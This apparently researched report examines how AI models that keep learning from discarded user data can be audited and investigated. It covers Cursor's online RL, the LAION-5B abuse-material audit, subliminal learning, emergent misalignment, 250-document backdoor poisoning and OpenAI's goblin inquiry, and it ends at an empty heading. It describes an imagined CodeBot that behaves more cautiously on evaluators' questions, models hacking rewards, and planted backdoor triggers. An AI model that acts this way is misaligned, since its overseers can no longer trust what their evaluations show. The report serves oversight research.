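# Overseeing AI models whose training data was never kept

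## What does it mean to train on data that are not kept, and which systems do it?

Most AI models are trained before release on a fixed collection of data, such as text, images or recordings. The developer usually keeps the collection on its servers, where staff or an outside auditor can go back to it if the model misbehaves. Some models also keep learning after release, from what people type and click, from a machine's sensors, or from messages on a phone. These data arrive continuously, take up a lot of space and are often private, so the company running the model may delete them once the model has learned from them, or may never receive them in readable form. In this report, such data are usually called an *ephemeral stream*. Auditors, accident investigators and researchers who later want to know why the model behaves as it does can examine the model, but not the data it learned from.

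### Weights, checkpoints and updates

Current AI models are long calculations containing adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has billions of them. It takes the opening of a sentence and calculates a probability for each possible next word, and changing the weights changes these probabilities. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, not in a separate list of facts or a folder of training documents. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and releasing a model means putting one checkpoint into service.

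Training sets the weights through a very large number of small corrections. In the simplest form each correction follows the rule

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t); x(t))

Here w(t) is the full list of weights after t corrections, and x(t) is the batch of data for this step. The loss, L, is a number that measures how badly the model does on that batch, for instance how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The gradient, ∇L, has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Each step, called an update, subtracts the gradient to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η is a small number that keeps the step short.

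A model with a single weight w shows what happens to the data. The model multiplies an input a by w to predict a number b, with the loss ½(wa − b)², so the gradient is a(wa − b). Suppose that w is 1, η is 0.1, and the current record has a = 2 and b = 3. The model predicts 2, the gradient is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2, and the new weight is 1.2. The next update starts from 1.2 and uses a new record, so deleting the pair (2, 3) after the subtraction does not change any later weight. The new weight also does not identify the pair, since a record with a = 1 and b = 3 would have given the same gradient. An update to a real model consists of billions of numbers and carries far more information about its batch, but x(t) still enters the rule once, and after that only its effect on the weights remains.

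Developers have technical reasons to keep old data. Many training runs go over the same examples several times. A model that learns only from new data also tends to lose what it learned from the old, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, and developers often counter this by mixing stored examples into the new batches. But neither practice requires a complete archive, and a system that learns from each record once can work without either.

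Much continual learning in commercial products uses reinforcement learning, where the model produces an output (a rollout), some procedure scores it, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is the reward signal. A basic version of the rule is

w(t+1) = w(t) + η · R · ∇log π(a | s)

where s is the situation, a is the output the model chose, π(a | s) is the probability it gave to that output, and R is the reward. A positive reward raises the probability and a negative one lowers it. The batch x(t) now consists of situations, outputs and rewards together. In a live product these are what the user had on the screen, what the model offered and what the user did next, and anyone who wanted to recheck the update would need all of it.

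### Where a system stores what it learns

People say that a chatbot "learns" when it remembers their name, which has nothing to do with the update rule. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort continual learning into three levels according to the place where the adaptation sits:

- **In context.** The system takes account of earlier turns in the same conversation. When the session ends, the adaptation ends with it.
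- **In an external store.** The system writes notes or files that it can look up in later sessions. The memory features of chatbots work in this way, and so do systems that retrieve documents before answering.
- **In the weights.** Experience after release changes the model's parameters, and the change persists across sessions.

A system with none of these is frozen, so the same question has the same distribution of answers no matter who asks it or when. A system can also combine levels. For example, a coding assistant can follow the current conversation, keep a file of notes about a project, and run on weights that changed this morning.

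This discussion covers only learning in the weights, which is what "continual learning" means here unless otherwise noted. It is the only level at which the record can vanish while its effect on every later answer stays. A memory file, by contrast, is text, so an investigator can open it and a user can delete a line from it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026) likewise notes, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, that one can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

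New version releases are a borderline case. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave them out of their main focus because a release is a deliberate act by the developer, not an automatic response to experience. That distinction makes sense for their question, which is how to test a system that drifts, but it matters less for lost data. If a company trains a new version on users' conversations, deletes the conversations and then releases the model, they are as unavailable as if the model had learned from each one as it happened.

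### How long the data last

What an outsider can still examine depends mostly on the life of the data after the update. Four cases cover the range.

| Case | What happens to the record | What remains to examine a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The operator stores it with no fixed end date | The record itself |
| Kept for a retention window | The operator stores it for hours, days or months, then deletes it | The record, if the window is longer than a month |
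| Deleted at once | The operator deletes it as soon as the update is done | The weights, and any log the operator made of the update |
| Never held centrally | It stays on a phone or other device, and only a computed update leaves | The weights, and any combined updates the server saved |

The retention window is the time between a record's arrival and its deletion. A two-hour window is close to immediate deletion, while a ten-year window is, for most purposes, an archive.

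A company can learn quickly from its users and still keep the training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, the last eight of them after the public launch. Each cycle starts from logs of millions of real conversations. Meta filters the logs for privacy and safety, drops near-duplicates, and adjusts the mix so that no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% of the samples are opening exchanges. Annotators compare and rewrite responses, and Meta uses their judgements to train reward models, which guide the training of the next chat model. Each version therefore has a curated dataset that someone with access could study for as long as Meta keeps it. Most conversations are never included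 in these datasets because there are too many to use.

Recommender systems had been learning from live clicks long before that. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, described one called Monolith. It matched each user action with the features of the item on screen, trained on the result and sent updated weights to the live service every few minutes. But a second process took examples from the same queue and stored them for ordinary batch training. Many firms keep such logs for debugging, later training runs or dealing with abuse, so strict non-retention is the extreme case rather than the norm among systems that learn from use.

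### The loops at Cursor

The best-documented case among language models is Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. One of its models, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab runs every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

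They explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. This is positive exactly when p is above 25%. Training for higher reward therefore teaches the model to show suggestions only above that threshold, without a separate program to filter out the bad ones. The real product's reward is more complicated and also accounts for the length of a suggestion and jumps to other parts of the code.

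The reinforcement learning rule above gives a correct estimate only if the outputs in the batch came from the same weights that are being updated. Researchers call such data on-policy. After one update, the batch describes the previous model, so Cursor deploys the new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions to it. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which leaves room for 12 to 16 checkpoints a day. Each would be trained on roughly 25 to 33 million requests if traffic were even and every user's data were available for training, which they are not. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

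Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a larger model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Software in the editor turns users' behaviour into signals, such as whether an edit survives in the codebase or whether the user sends an annoyed follow-up. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from use of the current checkpoint, converts them into rewards and computes a change to all the weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5 with this training produced edits that persisted 2.28% more often and drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor's engineers also found the model earning reward in ways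 they had not intended, which matters for incident investigation.

Composer learns from live use only in the last stage of its training. Its main training takes place in simulated coding environments, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two earlier phases for that version, continued training on data to improve its knowledge of code and then large-scale reinforcement learning. So even for a model with a five-hour loop, much of the training material could in principle be kept in an ordinary archive.

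Cursor has little engineering reason to store the live part of its training data for later training. A reaction to Tab from a week ago concerns a model some 84 to 112 checkpoints back, and for Composer, Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old data would make the process harder and raise the risk of over-optimising. But neither post gives a storage period, so it would be wrong to conclude that Cursor deletes the interactions. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on the data of customers who switch on Privacy Mode. When a customer switches it off, Cursor "may use and store" code, prompts and editor actions to train its models. The phrase "deleted after use" in the overview applies to outside companies that run models for Cursor, not to Cursor's own copies. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, captured the same storage clause in a version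 dated 3 September 2026. In its *Privacy Policy*, Cursor promises to keep personal data "only for as long as necessary" for running the service and for needs such as legal compliance, but gives no number of days. Cursor is therefore best classed with the systems whose retention window is of unknown length and may be long.

### Data deleted at once

Firm examples of immediate deletion are harder to find among large commercial models, though the practice is technically easy. Cursor does something similar outside training. When it indexes a customer's codebase for search, the readable code "ceases to exist after the life of the request", but its database may keep file names, hashes (short fingerprints of files) and numerical summaries of the code. A trainer could treat its batches of data the same way.

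One reason not to keep training data is its volume. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses maintenance data from Bosch, the German engineering company, covering 25 product configurations over five years. With each new configuration, the model had to learn from new data without getting worse on products still in production. Storing all past sensor readings and retraining from scratch is often infeasible in such plants because the machines generate too much data. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives in the comparison. This result gives manufacturers a good commercial reason, largely unrelated to privacy, to use models whose training data is only partly kept.

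Test-time training is a more extreme form. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, uses the phrase as another name for continual learning in general. Computer scientists often use it more narrowly, to mean that the model makes a few updates on the document or image it has been given, just before or while it produces its answer. In many designs the system then discards the changed weights and starts the next task from the original checkpoint. If it also discards the input, an investigator trying to explain a bad answer has neither the data nor the exact model that produced it. If the system keeps the changes, this is the ordinary case of learning in the weights, with one person's document as the batch.

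### Data that never reach the developer

Federated learning moves the training to the data. Google began testing it in 2017 on Gboard, its keyboard for phones, where the aim was to predict the next word or suggestion without collecting what people type. A round goes as follows. The server sends the current weights w(t) to a group of phones, typically ones that are charging and idle. Each phone k runs several updates on its own n(k) examples and computes the difference Δ(k) between its new weights and the ones it received. It sends back only this difference. The server then takes an average, giving more say to phones with more examples:

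w(t+1) = w(t) + Σ (n(k)/n) Δ(k)

where n is the total number of examples in the round. Take two phones with 30 and 10 examples, and a single weight that the first phone wants to raise by 0.4 and the second to lower by 0.4. The average change is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2. The text stayed on the phones, and the server has a better model, or at least a different one.

Another technique, secure aggregation, hides even the individual differences. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its share and the other subtracts. In the example, the first phone's share is 0.3 and the second's is −0.1. If the random number is 5, they send 5.3 and −5.1. Neither figure is meaningful alone, but the sum is still 0.2, so the server can finish the round without seeing what any one phone contributed.

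A company that deletes its training data has a chance to examine them, sample them or compute a fingerprint of each batch first. With federated learning the developer never has that chance, and any check on the raw text would have to run on users' phones. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that weight changes can also accumulate separately for each user, creating personal models instead of one shared model. If this happens on the user's own computer, the developer may hold neither the data nor the resulting weights. Wilf-Townsend expects that a world of personal models would contain at least as many models as users.

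Cars and robots mostly do not train on data that are never kept. Their cameras record far more than a mobile connection can carry, so onboard software usually selects clips that seem useful, such as those showing hard braking or a disagreement between driver and system, and uploads them. The model is trained centrally on those clips, which the manufacturer can keep, and not on the discarded footage. But without that footage, an auditor cannot check what the clips were selected from. An auditor could watch every clip of a cyclist in the training set and still not know how many cyclists the cars passed without saving anything. A robot that updated its own weights on board, however, could train on footage and then discard it.

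### How far this has spread

Sources from the turn of 2026 agree that the largest general-purpose models generally did not yet learn from use by updating themselves. In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use, though he named Cursor's Tab as a product that came near. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable at the time, and was probably some way off. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative AI systems do not change their weights during use, though their customers may think they do. *Teaching AI to learn*, published in Transformer, attributes the apparent memory of Anthropic's Claude to a separate database, where the product saves chat information to consult later,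 rather than to changes in the model's weights.

These statements are old by the standards of the field, and they cover only whether the weights change while people are using the model. By that test Cursor's Tab is also frozen, for an hour and a half at a time. The systems differ in how soon users' behaviour affects the weights, from minutes for a recommender like Monolith to hours at Cursor and weeks or months for Meta's characters. The Oxford authors accept that developers of frozen models may collect feedback and train the next version on it. Live learning has also moved closer to frontier models in corporate ownership, because SpaceX, whose AI arm builds the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Cursor (2026) presented the deal as a source of computing power and cheaper models, and did not mention training Grok on live use.

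Researchers are working on the remaining obstacles. One of the harder ones has been making ordinary conversation usable as training data, and two 2026 papers offer ways to do it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* describes a loop in which a model works in the user's environment and the server collects a record of what happened, trains the model on lessons drawn from that record, and sends the improved model back out. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* needs no scores. It compares the model's response with what the same model would have done had it known the user's next message, then trains the model towards the version with hindsight. In tests, training on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, improved how well models followed instructions without damaging other abilities. Neither method depends on keeping the conversation after the update.

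Outsiders have little way to check how far the large developers have gone since those statements. According to the Oxford paper, the model someone uses today may be identical to yesterday's, and there is little transparency about how often it changes. A company could shorten its release cycle from months to days, training mainly on users' conversations, and customers would still see the same product name.

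## What do auditors use training data for, and what do they lose without it?

Auditors check a model on behalf of people who did not build it, such as regulators, customers or the public. They use its training data to answer five main questions, and each is harder to answer when the data was streamed and never kept.

Auditors use training data to check whether it contains illegal or dangerous material. They can compare the files with lists of known material or search them for particular subjects. The model's outputs are weak evidence either way. An image generator can combine things it learned from separate pictures, so it may produce an illegal image without having trained on one. A model may also refuse every request for illegal images despite having trained on thousands of them.

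Auditors also search training data for the wording of standard tests. Developers advertise their models' scores on these tests, and a model that has trained on the answers will score higher than its ability warrants. Without the data, an auditor can rewrite the questions and see whether the score drops, but a drop only suggests a leak and doesn't prove it. A model that learns from live use may also train on the evaluators' own prompts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that it could then learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe.

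Third, auditors use training data to check whom it leaves out. A bank that keeps Cursor's Privacy Mode on, for example, may be using a model that has learned little from firms like it. With the data, an auditor can count the languages, regions or age groups in it, if someone has recorded them or can infer them. Without the data, an auditor can still test the model and find that it works badly for some group, but the test can't show whether the model was trained on too few examples from that group or learned the wrong thing from many.

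Auditors also use training data to check whether anyone tampered with it and whether the developer described it accurately. Developers often publish a summary of what they collected and how they filtered it. If the data is gone, outsiders have to take that summary on trust.

### The LAION-5B audit

The clearest example of the value of access is LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5.8 billion captioned links to images on the web, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators. Fortune (2023) reported that in September 2023 a researcher told David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory that keywords in image descriptions pointed to child sexual abuse material in a public dataset.

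Most American institutions may not legally view child sexual abuse material, even to verify it, so Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several indirect methods. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, compares an image's fingerprint, which changes little when the image is resized, with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Cryptographic hashes find exact copies of known files. A nearest-neighbour search finds images whose numerical descriptions resemble that of a given image, including material that may not be on any list. Thiel also used machine-learning classifiers. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team reported its matches to the American clearing house for such material, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed them where possible.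 A news story in the AI Incident Database reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008, or roughly one link in six million.

LAION replied that it had applied its own "rigorous filters" before releasing the dataset. Only someone with the dataset could find out what those filters had missed. LAION (2024) later reported that the overwhelming majority of the matches had scored above 0.99 out of 1 on the dataset's own measure of unsafe content.

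LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It then compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. Many of the other links were probably dead by then. LAION could find the matches without opening any links because it had stored a hash of every image in early 2023 to guard against tampering. It published the cleaned version in August 2024. Stanford had also recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, and the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

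The tip reached Thiel more than a year after the dataset's release, and LAION's second search used lists that ran to July 2024. If LAION had screened its links once and deleted them after training, neither search could have happened. The audit established that the material was in the dataset, but not how much those images changed any model. It also covered only LAION-5B, and outsiders could not run the same search on a company's private collection. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) called the case an extreme example of a wider problem, which is that developers do not have or do not share clear records of their training material.

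An audit can also come early enough to affect a release. Google built its image generator Imagen partly on a LAION dataset. It kept Imagen from the public in 2022 after an audit of the data found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes (Fortune, 2023).

### How evaluations expire

Auditors can also test the model directly by giving it prompts and scoring the answers. These tests measure things that nobody could determine from the training data, such as how often the model refuses to write malicious software. But the results describe only one checkpoint, and they become outdated if the model keeps learning.

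Fazl Barez made this argument for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2026, using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months. Some are security researchers with good reasons to discuss attacks, and CodeBot becomes better at attacking software. Others, mostly legitimate professionals or annoyed developers, push back when it refuses a request. If updates reward satisfied users, CodeBot learns to give way to them more often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answer those more cautiously than ordinary users' questions. The original report is then no longer accurate, even though nobody has attacked the system.

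Barez concludes that a single audit before release is not enough, and that auditors would need continuing access to the training data, the updates and the current weights. He also suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again whenever it crosses that limit. He says none of these ideas is fully developed.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and Barez gives no measurements of how fast such a model would drift. Cursor can test each version of Composer before deploying it, but outside evaluators work more slowly. If Composer's five-hour cycle ran without a break, a two-week evaluation would end about 67 checkpoints after the one it examined.

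Keeping the data would help an auditor decide what to test again, though the results would still go out of date. For instance, if one month's data contained an unusual number of conversations about software exploits, the auditor would have a reason to repeat the malware tests first.

### Testing where a model could go

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can run a full set of tests after every update if a general-purpose system learns often and differently for each user. They propose evaluating the system's trajectory, the path it takes as it learns.

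Their method starts before release, in a sandbox where many copies of the system go through long series of interactions. Evaluators write some of these in advance, simulated users produce others by reacting to what the system does, and in some runs the system chooses its own next step. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning to test each copy's abilities and tendencies. The results show the range of behaviour the system can develop. The evaluators then train a monitor on the same records. This second model uses the system's current state and upcoming inputs to predict how its behaviour will change. After release, the monitor should warn the operator early enough to pause learning or return to an earlier checkpoint.

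The monitor has to read the inputs at least once, so this approach reduces the need to store data but still requires access to it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that might defeat the plan. The first is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system, a small difference d between two starting states grows roughly as

d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt)

where t is time and λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. Better measurement then buys little. If differences double every day, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only 3.3 days, since 2^3.3 is about 10. Weather forecasts have the same problem even though meteorologists know the governing equations well.

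The other obstacle is that a learning system may have several stable end states, or attractors, each reached from different starting points. Every run in the sandbox could settle into good behaviour while some rare sequence of inputs leads to a bad state that no run came near. Evaluators can show that such a state exists with one example, but to rule it out they would have to know about every possible path. An attacker can search for the rare sequence.

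It is still unclear whether real systems behave like this. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend collecting evidence from today's products and designing learning methods that remain predictable, for example by limiting how much experience a system accumulates. For now, most of their evidence on weight changes comes from ordinary one-off training. In one example, rewarding a model for a "nerdy" conversational style made it mention goblins more often.

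### Harmless-looking data

So far it might seem that an auditor with a complete archive would have little to worry about. Recent experiments suggest otherwise.

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers and trained a second copy of the same base model on the rest. That copy often named the owl as its favourite animal, though a reader would have found no mention of owls in its training data.

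Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that the first model, the teacher, and the second, the student, started from the same weights, and that Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its preference. Let J be the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. If the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, its first update points approximately along JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and Δ is

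Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. To this approximation, a small first step either brings the student closer to the teacher or has no effect in that direction, whatever the subject of the training examples. The argument covers small steps and a shared starting point. It does not tell an auditor how strongly a particular trait will pass to the student.

The strength of subliminal learning depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same 25,800 number sequences, generated by a teacher model that favoured cats. A student trained by updating all its weights named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. Another was trained with the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small add-on to the weights, and it named the cat 87% of the time.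 An auditor who approved the dataset after testing only the first student would not have anticipated the second student's preference for cats.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that it depends on LoRA and disappears when all the weights can change. But Feng and colleagues found that it returns with 500,000 examples, so it does not depend on LoRA. More reassuringly, Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving students mentioned wolves in up to 50% of answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but in about 13% without those instructions, compared with 9% before training.

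Ordinary prose can also pass on a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up an animal preference from faithful paraphrases of other texts. A preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points when they contradicted the preference. But Feng and colleagues note that in a related set-up, where the teacher answers everyday questions, people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference by reading the text carefully.

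In these experiments, a student model learns from a teacher model, whereas a live data stream comes partly from people. But Cursor's batches also contain the model's own suggestions, and users may paste in text from other AI systems built on the same base model. Feng and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds when a model learns from its own output.

### When narrow training has broad effects

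Training data can also have unexpected effects even when its contents are visible. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model then gave disturbing answers, including some about harming people, to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

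An auditor with this dataset would certainly have found the insecure code, but would have had difficulty judging how it would affect the model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that insecure code presented as teaching material did not have the broader effect. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. The effect also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 and still showed no significant wider change. The same data can therefore produce a model that only writes insecure code or one that behaves badly more broadly, depending on when training stops.

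Retained data are still useful here because an auditor can experiment with them. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) passed harmful training data through models that had not yet trained on them and recorded the average internal representation. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After training, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. An auditor could use these distances to choose which questions to ask, but not to predict whether a new dataset will cause the problem at all. The calculation needs only the average, which a developer could save before deleting the data.

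Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, went further and recovered models' hidden preferences for particular animals without knowing what to look for. They had one teacher model produce datasets for several tasks, trained the same base model separately on each, and compared the weight changes. The changes due to the task varied between datasets, while the change due to the preference stayed much the same. They isolated this common part and amplified it until the model brought up the animal in unrelated answers. The method requires several separate datasets from the same teacher, or the separate weight updates from training on them. A training stream that mixes thousands of users' data into each batch provides neither unless the operator keeps them separate.

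Audits have so far missed other hidden traits. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) transferred a tendency to agree with users from a teacher model to a student model, although the training signal excluded the words that express agreement or correction. The student acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four different audits missed the tendency.

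### Two hundred and fifty documents

Poisoning training data means adding material that makes the model misbehave. An attacker may use it to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase, so the model can pass them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish. One hundred documents were too few. The largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control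 a certain share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

An auditor who read a random sample of the documents would almost certainly miss the ones that contain the trigger phrase. A search of the whole archive could find them, but only if the auditor knew what to look for. The archive is most useful after someone has discovered the phrase, when investigators can search for every document that contains it and perhaps learn where those documents came from.

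The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not hold for live products. Souly and colleagues tested a simple kind of misbehaviour and did not check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also used documents, while much of Cursor's training signal is whether people accept a suggestion. But if the number of poisoned examples needed also stays roughly constant in a stream of user data, a growing user base gives an attacker more chances to insert them, and the added clean data does not make the attack harder. In some of their experiments, further clean training gradually weakened a backdoor. A continually learning model might therefore carry a backdoor for a week and lose it before anyone runs a test, and the only evidence would be in old checkpoints and the deleted data.

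### Which questions need the data

Auditors depend on training data most directly for questions about what it contained, such as whether it held illegal images, whether it included a published test, which groups it left out or whether the developer described it correctly. To answer these questions, they need either the data itself or a check made while it still existed. Testing the model can raise a suspicion on any of these points but can rarely settle it.

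Auditors who only inspect the data would often misjudge whether it will make a model behave badly. The number sequences looked harmless, and the effect of the insecure code depended on its presentation, the model and the length of training. To judge this, auditors need to test the model itself, preferably with access to the earlier checkpoint, the training settings and enough data to repeat part of the run. Detecting poisoning takes both inspection and testing, since a search of the data can find a known pattern but will often miss a new one.

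Some facts relevant to an audit take up little space. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where synthetic data came from and testing the model that generated it for unwanted traits. An operator could record which model wrote each part of a batch and keep that record, along with the model for testing, long after deleting the text.

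## How do incident investigators use training records, and where do they get stuck without them?

Auditors look for faults a model might have, whereas incident investigators trace a known fault, such as an odd habit or a security hole in suggested code, back to its cause in training. Investigators usually work for the developer, since nobody else has the records, and outsiders learn of an inquiry only if the company publishes an account. OpenAI, Google and Cursor have published a few accounts detailed enough to show which records led to the cause and which steps the company could have taken without those records.

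### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, just after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff investigated its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check for those too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company eventually traced the use of these words to a reward used in training.

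OpenAI first counted words in ChatGPT's answers and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common after GPT-5.1 launched, and "gremlin" 52% more common. This comparison required answers from before and after the launch. If OpenAI had deleted the earlier answers, it would have had old counts only for words it was already tracking, which probably would not have included "goblin". Staff could still have given the same prompts to GPT-5.1 and its predecessor, if they had kept both models. That would have revealed a change in the model, but not how often users saw the word.

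Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, Nerdy, was a set of instructions to be playful, enthusiastic and "unapologetically nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate per response was therefore (66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5), or about 78 times, the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. A habit picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. OpenAI found this pattern in live traffic labelled with the personality setting, which is probably the easiest record to replace. Staff could have run GPT-5.4 with each set of instructions and counted the mentions, if they had thought to test personalities.

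The Nerdy instructions explained some of the whimsy, but not why it had grown from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to the rollouts with the words.

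A short calculation shows why this was a good comparison to make. Suppose that a fraction p of the answers to some prompt contain a word, and that each update multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. For a small step of size η,

Δp ≈ η · p(1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the average reward of answers with the word and R₀ the average of those without. Say the word appears in 1% of answers, the gap in reward is 0.2 and η is 0.5. One step then adds about 0.1 percentage points, which sounds negligible, but after ten steps the word is roughly two and a half times as common.

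Without the rollouts, OpenAI could have generated new ones from an old checkpoint and scored them again, if it still had the tasks and the procedure that computed the reward. Cursor could not do the same for its live training, because its reward comes from what a particular programmer did after seeing a suggestion, and nobody can make that programmer see the same suggestion for the first time again.

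Even with the rollouts, OpenAI's comparison does not establish that the goblins themselves caused the high scores. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the scores may have been for the general tone. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by removing the goblins from saved answers and scoring those answers again, but it reports no such test. It also does not explain why the reward favoured creatures.

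The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions, so the formula above predicts no change elsewhere. But goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. This comparison required samples from several points in the run. With only the final model, staff would have seen goblins in both settings without knowing that the mentions had increased together, though saved checkpoints would have let them repeat the measurement and narrow down when the change began.

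Last, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, the example answers used to teach the model how to respond. Many contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also too common, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search supported the idea of a feedback loop, in which a reward makes a word more common in the answers a model generates during training, some of those answers become fine-tuning examples, and the next model starts out overusing the word. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. If OpenAI had deleted the fine-tuning data, it could still have observed that increase in the model's answers, but it could not have confirmed that the training data contained goblins.

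The inquiry was also slow. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November and retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. If OpenAI had kept rollouts for only 30 days, those from GPT-5.1 would have been gone long before anyone suspected that a reward was the cause. Four months is enough time to produce about 580 checkpoints at the pace of Cursor's Composer.

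### An update that users preferred

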